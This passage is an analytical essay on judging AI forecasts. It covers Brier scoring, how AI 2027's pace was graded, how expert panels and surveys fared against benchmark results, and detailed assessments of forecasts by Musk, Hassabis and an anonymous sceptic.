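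Andrew Critch, for example, gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He will score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 if it does and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.56 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question requires no knowledge and always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 over many questions has done worse than someone who answered 50% each time.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. By her own belief, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she expects the best score when she announces the chance she believes.

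### One forecast at three check dates

"Several years" comes without a probability, so a judge has to assume one before scoring it. Here the judge assumes that the speaker's own probabilities follow the lognormal curve that describes how readers interpret the phrase. This is a strong assumption, partly because the curve assigns no probability to the event never happening. The curve gives the event a 23% chance of happening within 3 years, 55% within 5 and 91% within 10. The judge calculates a Brier score at each date and averages the three.

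If the event happens in year 4, the scores are (0.23 − 0)² = 0.05, (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20 and (0.91 − 1)² = 0.01, which average 0.09. The last column of the table gives the average score for an invented sceptic who put the chances at 5%, 15% and 40%.

| The event happens | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Average | Sceptic's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before year 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
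| between years 3 and 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| between years 5 and 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| not by year 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

If nothing happens for ten years, the 91% accounts for most of the "several years" forecast's poor score. If the event comes in year 7, the two forecasters get almost the same score, although one sounded much more optimistic. The three scores also depend on a single event, so a good average may be luck. A judge needs dozens of forecasts from the same person to learn much about their skill from the average.

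### What a judge can say before the last date

If the event has not happened after five years, the "several years" forecast averages a score of 0.18 on the first two dates and the sceptic's forecast averages 0.01. The sceptic is then well ahead, but the table shows that this lead would disappear if the event came in year 7.

The judge can also work out what the original forecast now implies. The curve put 55% of its probability on the first five years, which have passed without the event. The new median falls halfway through the remaining 45%, where the cumulative probability reaches 78%, about 7.2 years from the start. A speaker who has learned nothing else should now expect to wait a little over two more years and should give the event a 79% chance of happening by year 10.

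Five years without the event are evidence against the speaker, though not very strong. She had given that result a 45% chance and the sceptic had given it 85%, or 1.9 times as much. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by about 65 to 35.

A forecast is neither right nor wrong until its last date passes or an event settles it early. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* sensibly applies this rule to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage gets "Wrong", because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. But the claim that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 gets "Open", because it still had 18 months left, and the later claims about superintelligence get "Pending".

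Leaving unsettled forecasts out of a forecaster's record biases it. Suppose a hundred people each predict that a different event will happen within ten years, and half of the events do happen, spread evenly over the decade. After five years, 25 forecasts have come true and none has failed, because the other 75 still have time. A judge who counts only the settled forecasts will report a perfect record, even though only half of the hundred will turn out right. If the same people had predicted that their events would *not* happen within ten years, the judge would report 25 failures and no successes. Marking all the unsettled forecasts as wrong, or all as right, would also distort the record. The judge should wait until a whole batch of forecasts has come due, or list the unsettled ones next to the rest.

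In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% sure of each forecast, so she expected to get about four out of five right on each list. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored all ten forecasts with five months of the year left. At that point she could settle a forecast only if AI could already do the task, which would make a forecast on the first list right and one on the second list wrong. She had already decided that one forecast on the second list was wrong, because she thought AI could now write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, but when she looked more closely she found the case more ambiguous.

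### How fast was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* gave dates for many events, so a judge can measure how far reality is behind its schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this through the end of 2025. It reports a "pace of progress", where 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation shows how the ratio works. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two to three months, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives a pace between a third and a half of the scenario's, and the team's figure was 44%. The team did the same for 15 predictions, averaged the results within categories such as compute, and combined the categories. The result was between 58%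 and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the team settled on roughly 65%.

The team then used the pace of 0.65 to adjust the dates in the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and with that adjustment the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

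In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and uses 75% as the working figure. At 75%, the first fully automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The single percentage depends on how the team groups the predictions. If each of the 15 counts equally, the pace for 2025 is 75% (mean) or 84% (median) instead of about 65%. The team grouped them because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, and it didn't want compute to dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but it moves the answer by as much as 26 percentage points.

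The percentage also combines very different results. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory that the team's model should have produced, but 0.66 times as fast as the one on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

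The strangest component is *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up AI software research, which scored only 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo said the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about where the scenario had begun, even though uplift had grown at roughly the expected speed in between. Eli Lifland gave much the same reason but described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83%, so the two accounts of the number conflict. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the team was comparing one educated guess with another.

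The valuation figure has a different weakness, which is that a private company's valuation can jump when it raises money and then stay the same for months. Lifland noted a few months after the grading that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario. The measured pace had gone from 44% of the scenario's to near 100% without a comparable change in the technology.

It's also unclear how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from faster progress. For the second grading, the team dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual results had been far behind, and for late-2025 compute. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal systems. Comparing the two figures would require grading the same list of predictions twice.

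The most serious limit of a pace is that it covers only the predictions whose dates have passed. In *AI 2027*, the events up to 2026 mostly continue existing trends, with better agents, higher revenue and bigger data centers. The dramatic changes begin in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. One commenter at Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, and objected that the first one coming true doesn't imply the second. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, expected the scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029, but didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. If he is right, *AI 2027* could keep a pace of 75% for years and still be badly wrong about its most important predictions.

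### Panels that forecast benchmarks and milestones

Most panels of experts and professional forecasters have expected slower progress on tests than AI systems went on to make.

The longest record is AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers. In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared their answers on 32 milestones with events up to 2023. He reported that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

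The dates in Alexander's table don't quite support the even split, since they give six early milestones and seven or eight late ones, depending on whether half a year counts as late. More importantly, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were for 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, and all six early milestones came from those 15. The other nine weren't due yet in 2023. They come due at the end of December 2026, and somebody should then grade the whole group again.

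When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the new panel did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. None could have been late by 2023, because the panel's earliest date was 2024. The nine early ones are better evidence, since eight came before the panel's 90% range began. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. AI had reached three others before the researchers answered. For example, the panel expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019.

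Alexander suspects that researchers answer with whatever number of years sounds reasonable. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty. The surveys were six years apart, but the typical forecast date moved only three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel's forecasts looked good partly because progress happened to match the numbers researchers usually give.

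The hardest tasks have produced the largest errors. The 2016 panel gave 2066 as the year AI would prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and the 2022 panel gave 2037. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*, from November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A strict judge would want a theorem that AI proved alone, but if the proof stands and the milestone allows a human partner, AI reached it 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

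In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the Hypermind platform to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022. They underestimated progress most on the two benchmarks that language models could attempt, MATH and MMLU. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. The other two forecasts were much closer. They predicted 73.0% on a test of recognizing actions in videos, and the result was 75.3%. On a test of resisting deliberately misleading images, they predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

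The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament in 2022 (described in Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments on shorter-term questions) made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. For questions that wouldn't resolve for decades, the Institute rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

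The first AI forecasts to be assessed scored poorly. The Institute's later assessment covered three benchmark scores for mid-2025, on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and the first gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but two companies announced gold-level results in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts at 8.6%, for a score of 0.84.

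The tournament's best-known forecast, the arrival date of "advanced AI", can't be scored yet. The term meant a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to catch it out, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range starting in 2035, while the AI experts' median was 2046, with a range starting in 2029. Hadshar notes that the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' answers grew by 35%. Given the benchmark results, the superforecasters' growing agreement isn't a sign of accuracy. The Institute's current panel of experts has made forecasts for 2030, such as AI's share of American electricity use, which can't be scored yet either.

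The yearly AI forecasting survey for 2025 had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened by the end of the year.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
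| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two rows have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some people forecast from the older score. The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The starting figure they used was out of date, but even tripling the real total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion.

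People also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings went up under the survey's rules, so the median forecasts get a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

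### What happened to quoted forecasts

Jessica Taylor's collection of individual forecasts shows the opposite pattern. Of the 12 forecasts about 2025, some of them made in 2023 or 2024, she judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false, likely false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth was her own guess that models would still fail at a small word puzzle. The correct forecast was Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

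Some of the nine were far off. One person predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all office jobs after six more months of improvement. Others were wrong by months. An anonymous forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Another predicted an open Chinese model as good as o3 by September 2025, and a similar one came out the next quarter. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof Zvi describes holds up, something very similar to what McLau predicted happened less than a year after his deadline, but with another company's model.

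A judge should record how late the event was as well as whether it met the deadline, because a verdict of "false" doesn't show the size of the miss. Missing by eleven months is a clear failure for a forecast about next year, but would hardly matter for a forecast of "several years".

Rodney Brooks's dated forecasts, which were mostly sceptical, did better than most of those in Taylor's collection. His doubts about electric cars and driverless taxis have held up so far. So has his forecast that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive in 2023 at the earliest. He later decided that it was large language models and that it had arrived in 2023, though he noted that the key idea, the transformer, already existed when he made the forecast. But Brooks gives dates without probabilities, so a Brier score for his forecasts wouldn't be meaningful. Many are also "no earlier than" forecasts,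 which a cautious person can often get right by choosing late dates.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it grades 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The authors grade their own predictions, and the hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because getting half right would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were nearly certain.

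### Why the records disagree

The panels mostly expected too little of AI, at least on tests of language and mathematics, while the people in Taylor's collection expected too much. One likely reason is that Taylor's forecasts aren't a random sample. As she warns, people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive things soon.

The effect can appear even if forecasters are right on average. Suppose nine people predict the same event, one for each year from 2025 to 2033, and it happens in 2029. Their average is exactly right, but someone who checks at the end of 2026 will find that only two forecasts have come due and both were too early. That person may conclude that AI forecasters always exaggerate. Any collection weighted toward near-term forecasts has this problem.

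The 2025 survey suggests that believing AGI is near doesn't make people bad at predicting next year's test scores. Its participants came mainly through the organizers' newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they resembled the bolder forecasters in Taylor's collection. Yet their median forecast was too high on only one of five benchmarks, and those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

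The two records differ in how the forecasts were collected. In the survey, everyone answered the same questions and a median removed the extremes, whereas Taylor had to rely on individual statements that somebody had thought worth publishing. Cotra is a case in between. She came third among the 421, but her individual forecasts overestimated almost every benchmark. Selection probably explains most of the difference between the two records, though it can't explain why the panels' forecasts were too low.

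Another possible reason is that panels usually forecast tests, while individuals talk about jobs and businesses, where progress is slower. There is good evidence that the kind of task matters. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes his own mistake. He had expected the time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Together these make a gap of 40 to 60 times, or between five and six doublings, which takes about two years at METR's 131 days per doubling. Two careful people watching the same models could therefore disagree by two years about when AI can do "a month of work" if they had different tasks in mind. Naam argues that gaps of this kind are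 growing, and that results on real research tasks at OpenAI are falling further behind both *AI 2027* and METR's trend.

Survey respondents did fairly well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern roughly threefold, which doesn't fit the pattern of "fast on tests, slow in use". Cotra predicted $17 billion in revenue, when the total was over $30 billion, and remarks that this is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI forecasts. Revenue is a real-world effect, but it measures what customers pay, and they may pay for a tool that does only a small part of somebody's job. A judge should check which effect a forecast is about before marking it down for optimism.

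Different definitions also explain some of the conflict, especially over AGI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave "advanced AI" even odds of arriving by 2060. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to fully replace human labor, or transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. About 26% of them gave this at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arrive within 50 years. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. These two estimates are inconsistent, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100.

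With that much variation from one group of careful people, a panel's "2060" and a company head's "a few years" may not be about the same machine. Still, most of the forecasts about 2025 would have been wrong even with better definitions. The one about Humanity's Last Exam named a test, a score and a date, and the best model got half the forecast score. A clearer definition could change the verdict on Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. Taylor called it mostly false but hard to judge, because AI is so much better at some things than at others.

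## Four forecasts judged from start to finish

### Musk on a novel, new physics and new technology

Elon Musk had already made a similar forecast in 2023, and he gave examples that make it easier to judge. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at a New York Times conference on 29 November 2023 (date from Meyer, 2023, *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*). Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen, then asked how soon he expected AGI.

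In Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), Musk first checked whether Sorkin meant AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything". He then said "we're less than three years from" AI that "can write as good a novel as, say, JK Rowling, or discover new physics ...". He called outperforming people who use computers a higher bar, and did not say when AI would reach it.

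A judge should work from the transcript, because press reports changed what was predicted. A news report preserved on News Sniffer says Musk predicted AI that solves problems like the human brain, and leaves out the novel, the physics and the technology. It also says Jensen Huang put that milestone at least a decade away, although DailyAI reported at about the same time that he had predicted five years.

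Musk's "less than three years", counted from 29 November 2023, ends on 28 November 2026. Because he gave a number, the judge doesn't need the convention for "several years".

The word "or" is harder to interpret. "She can speak French or German" normally means that she can speak both, but "she will bring wine or beer" means that she will bring at least one of them. Musk seems to have been listing things that the smartest people can do, so the more natural reading is that AI would be able to do all three. The judge can report both readings.

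The criteria should also exclude anything AI had done before Musk spoke, since he was predicting a change. In October 2022, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply some tables of numbers. On the day of the interview, DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures that its software had predicted. If results like these counted as new technology, the forecast would already have been true when he made it.

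**The novel.** Length is no longer an obstacle. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens, and a model that takes in a million tokens can keep the whole story available while it writes. The difficulty is deciding what "as good" means. Sales can't settle it, because they depend partly on the author's name. When Rowling published a crime novel as Robert Galbraith in 2013, it sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and then it became a bestseller.

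For a fairer test, a publisher could print an AI novel and several new novels by successful authors in plain covers, without names, and ask a few hundred readers to rate them. No AI novel seems to have passed such a test in public, or to have found readers on anything like Rowling's scale. AI may still be able to write one, since perhaps nobody has tried hard enough. But Musk chose the deadline, and if the lack of a test excused a forecast with a deadline, no forecast about what AI "can" do would ever fail, so this part gets "not shown".

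**New physics.** AI's most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one family of shapes. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians can hardly have reviewed all 722 manuscripts in under two months, so a judge should count only the Lean proofs for now. A person must still check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new.

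The manuscripts aren't physics, however good they are. A computer can confirm a theorem without any information about the world, because the theorem only has to follow from its assumptions. A claim in physics can follow from its assumptions and still be false, because those assumptions may not hold in nature, and only a measurement can show whether they do.

The same unreleased model produced OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The famous open problem about them is the mathematical question of whether their solutions always stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. Real water consists of molecules and never reaches infinite speed, so a proof either way would settle a question about the equations without predicting anything new about water.

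To count as new physics, a result should therefore be a claim about nature that AI was the first to propose and that a measurement has confirmed. A lenient judge might also allow a new formula derived from an accepted theory. The mathematics manuscripts don't meet either standard, so this part also gets "not shown".

**New technology.** The best-known candidate from 2026 is weak because the credit for it is disputed. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Dated records of what the group gave Claude and what Claude added could settle who deserves the credit.

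Even with full credit, a second problem would remain, because an enzyme system found in nature isn't yet a technology. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence bacteria use against viruses, for years before researchers showed in 2012 how to aim it at any chosen stretch of DNA.

A less famous result fits Musk's words better. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, a second program scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centers. Google was already using the rule at the time of the announcement and said it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve works on any problem where a program can score the answer, whereas AlphaTensor was limited to multiplying tables of numbers.

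People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. A strict judge could say those people did the inventive part, and a lenient one could answer that most engineers also get their problems from somebody else.

| | Strict criteria | Lenient criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Not shown | Not shown |
| New physics | Not shown | Not shown |
| New technology | Not shown | Right, since 2025 at the latest |
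| Forecast, if AI must do all three | Wrong | Wrong |
| Forecast, if one is enough | Wrong | Right |

The verdict is "wrong", because the forecast counts as right only if both doubtful choices are made in Musk's favour. A fair judge who made them that way would have to admit that the forecast then had very little content.

He didn't mention mathematics, and he wasn't wildly wrong about it. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes OpenAI as expecting only "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. If the manuscripts hold up, OpenAI's forecast was too cautious in at least one field.

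### A sceptic's forecast with no date

Around the start of 2024, a reader commented under *2023 in AI predictions*, an earlier list in Jessica Taylor's yearly series. The reader predicted that none of seven listed things would happen "without a breakthrough substantially more significant than the invention of transformers".

| What AI will not do without the breakthrough | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Invent new things in science and technology roughly as people do, without narrow training for the task | 80% |
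| Routinely advise company executives on strategy, as more than a search engine | 75% |
| Do the same for politicians | 72% |
| Learn to drive from a human teacher in about as many lessons as a person | 67% |
| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) after training on about as many problems as a contestant sees in a lifetime | 65% |
| Play superhuman Diplomacy after about as many games as a human player | 60% |
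| Play superhuman Go after about as many games as a human player | 55% |

The comment gives a probability for every item, which most company heads don't, and several items are quite precise. But it has no date, so there is never a point at which the sceptic's forecast can be judged. Musk also gave no date when he said in his interview that "we'll have digital God" by the time courts decide the copyright lawsuits over AI training, but his forecast can be judged when the lawsuits end.

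The condition causes more trouble than the missing date. Each forecast has four possible outcomes:

| | No such breakthrough | Such a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it | Wrong | Right |
| AI doesn't do it | Right | Right |

Only one of the four outcomes makes the forecast wrong, and a defender can explain away even that one. If AI wins olympiad gold after very little practice, somebody must have found a way to make it learn quickly, and the defender can call this the breakthrough. The defender is then using the success itself as evidence that the condition was met. A judge can prevent this only by defining "breakthrough" without mentioning any of the seven items.

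### What would count as the breakthrough?

The transformer's own advantage over the older LSTM networks, a 352-fold saving in computation by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, gives a scale. "Substantially more significant" should mean at least about three times that, so here is a possible definition:

*A single method, first described after 1 January 2024, that lets a model reach the same performance with less than a thousandth of the computation or training examples, in a test by people who didn't invent it.*

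The word "single" matters because ordinary progress would soon satisfy the condition without it. Many small improvements would add up to a thousandfold gain in efficiency in just under four years at Epoch AI's newer estimate of a sixfold gain each year, and in about seven and a half years at the older estimate of 2.5-fold.

Under this definition, the breakthrough has almost certainly not happened yet. The most obvious candidate is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which became widely known in September 2024. But even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the total gain since the comment would be only about 180-fold, and reasoning training can account for only part of that. A defender could reasonably object that computation is the wrong measure, because reasoning models solve problems that older models couldn't have solved at any affordable size. A judge who accepts this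 objection could ask a panel of researchers to compare the two inventions instead.

The threshold also made the sceptic's claim a strong one. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Sam Altman's bet that somebody will find a new design that is "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Dubach thinks Altman is probably right, because several papers have proved that the transformer's worst weaknesses follow from its mathematics. But a gain of only that size wouldn't meet the sceptic's condition, so if Altman's design arrived and AI then did all seven things, the sceptic would have been wrong about all of them.

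A deadline of 1 January 2034 gives the forecasts ten years, with a first check on 1 January 2029. Having a deadline makes them safer for the sceptic, who originally ruled these things out for ever. In return, the judge should cancel the forecast if the breakthrough comes first, so that the sceptic gets no credit for things AI does after it.

### Olympiad gold from a human-sized training set

Olympiad contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Human graders give each written proof up to 7 points, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model worked under the same time limits without tools or internet, as *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly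 the score needed for gold that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes a similar result from Google and OpenAI's claim that its own model used only general-purpose techniques.

These results don't settle the sceptic's forecast, because it includes words about training and OpenAI hasn't published how many problems it trained its model on. Without those words, the forecast would have looked likely to fail when it was only 19 months old.

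The limit needs a number, and 100,000 different problems is generous, because a contestant who works through twenty every day for ten years sees 73,000. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, an olympiad geometry program announced in January 2024, trained on 100 million computer-generated examples, a thousand times the limit. An ordinary language model probably exceeds it too, since its training text includes a large part of the mathematics on the web.

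The verdict could change depending on how a judge treats repeated attempts and how hard the year's problems are. A model may attempt the same practice problem thousands of times, which a person never does. The comment limits the number of problems, not attempts, so a judge should allow this, though a stricter one might not. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. A judge could require gold in two consecutive years so that one easy exam matters less.

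In the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one reader considers a different restriction and gives a 30% to 35% chance that an AI that has never trained on contest problems will win by 2026. Another thinks such training is fair, as long as the model hasn't seen anything from after the new problems became public. The sceptic's limit falls between these two positions, because it lets the AI practise, but only about as much as a person does.

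The verdict is "open" and may stay that way, because a laboratory would have to remove nearly all the mathematics from its training text to meet the limit, which would make its product worse. If nobody does that by 2034, the judge should record "untested" instead of "right".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much more useful forecasts about the same olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives their chances that an AI would be able to win gold within the time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. If the 2025 results meet their other conditions, a forecast of 8% would get a Brier score of 0.85 and one of 16% would get 0.71. Both scores are poor, but the result would favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one.

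### New things in science and technology

The sceptic was most confident, at 80%, about the first item, which is almost the opposite of the third part of Musk's forecast, so judging both is a good test of fairness. A judge who counts AlphaEvolve as an inventor when judging Musk's forecast can't easily dismiss it when judging the sceptic's, since general language models proposed its ideas. A judge who calls both forecasts right has usually been lenient with both speakers.

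The sceptic's item is also broader than Musk's, because "science" can include mathematics. If the criteria require a general model, a result that specialists accept as new, and people who supply the question but no important step of the answer, the Lean-checked manuscripts may well meet them all. But OpenAI hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it is general or how much help people gave it. Alpoge's part in the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also raises the question of how much help Claude had.

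For now, the forecast is probably wrong if mathematics counts, and still undecided if it doesn't. If it is wrong, its 80% probability gets a Brier score of 0.64. A fair judge could still side with the sceptic by stressing the phrase "roughly the way humans do it", because no person writes 722 manuscripts at once. But the phrase seems to exclude narrow programs, such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, rather than general programs that work quickly.

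The only person who replied to the comment asked when AI would first make AI research 2, 10 or 100 times as productive. Those thresholds would have been easier to date, though not easier to measure. Anthropic's employees would say that AI had passed the tenfold threshold by October 2026. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration is 1.9, just short of the lowest threshold, and it measures the pace of progress rather than productivity.

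### Hassabis's "3-5 years"

Reports of Yann LeCun's view differ too much to test him on "several years", though he would be the obvious choice. The Decoder reports that he said AGI is several years off. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* says in one line that human-level AI "might take ten years" and in another that it may be "at least a decade" away. If it arrived eight years after he spoke, "several years" would be roughly right and "at least a decade" would be wrong.

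Demis Hassabis's forecast is recorded in his exact words and names an event. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying in 2025 that a benchmark for AGI would be AI that can "invent their own hypotheses" about science, "not just prove existing ones". His examples were coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis and working out relativity from the information Einstein had. He thought this was "probably like 3-5 years away".

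Counted generously, from the first day of 2025 for the start and the last day for the end, the period runs from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2030. Taylor also lists the forecast under 2030. Hassabis has given other dates since, but those are new forecasts. "Probably" means a chance of more than 50%, but how much more is unclear.

A laboratory could test the relativity example by training a model only on text from before 1905, when Einstein published his first paper on relativity, and seeing whether it arrives at the same theory. Success would be strong evidence, provided no later text had leaked into the training data. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because so little text survives from before 1905 that the model might simply be worse than today's.

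The other example is hard to judge by 2030. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it was 1900 before David Hilbert included it in his famous list of problems for the new century. Nobody could be sure in December 2030 that a conjecture from that summer was equally important. A more practical criterion would be this:

*By 31 December 2030, an AI has stated a scientific hypothesis that no person had suggested, and either experiments by two independent groups have confirmed it or a panel named in advance ranks it among the ten most important open questions in its field.*

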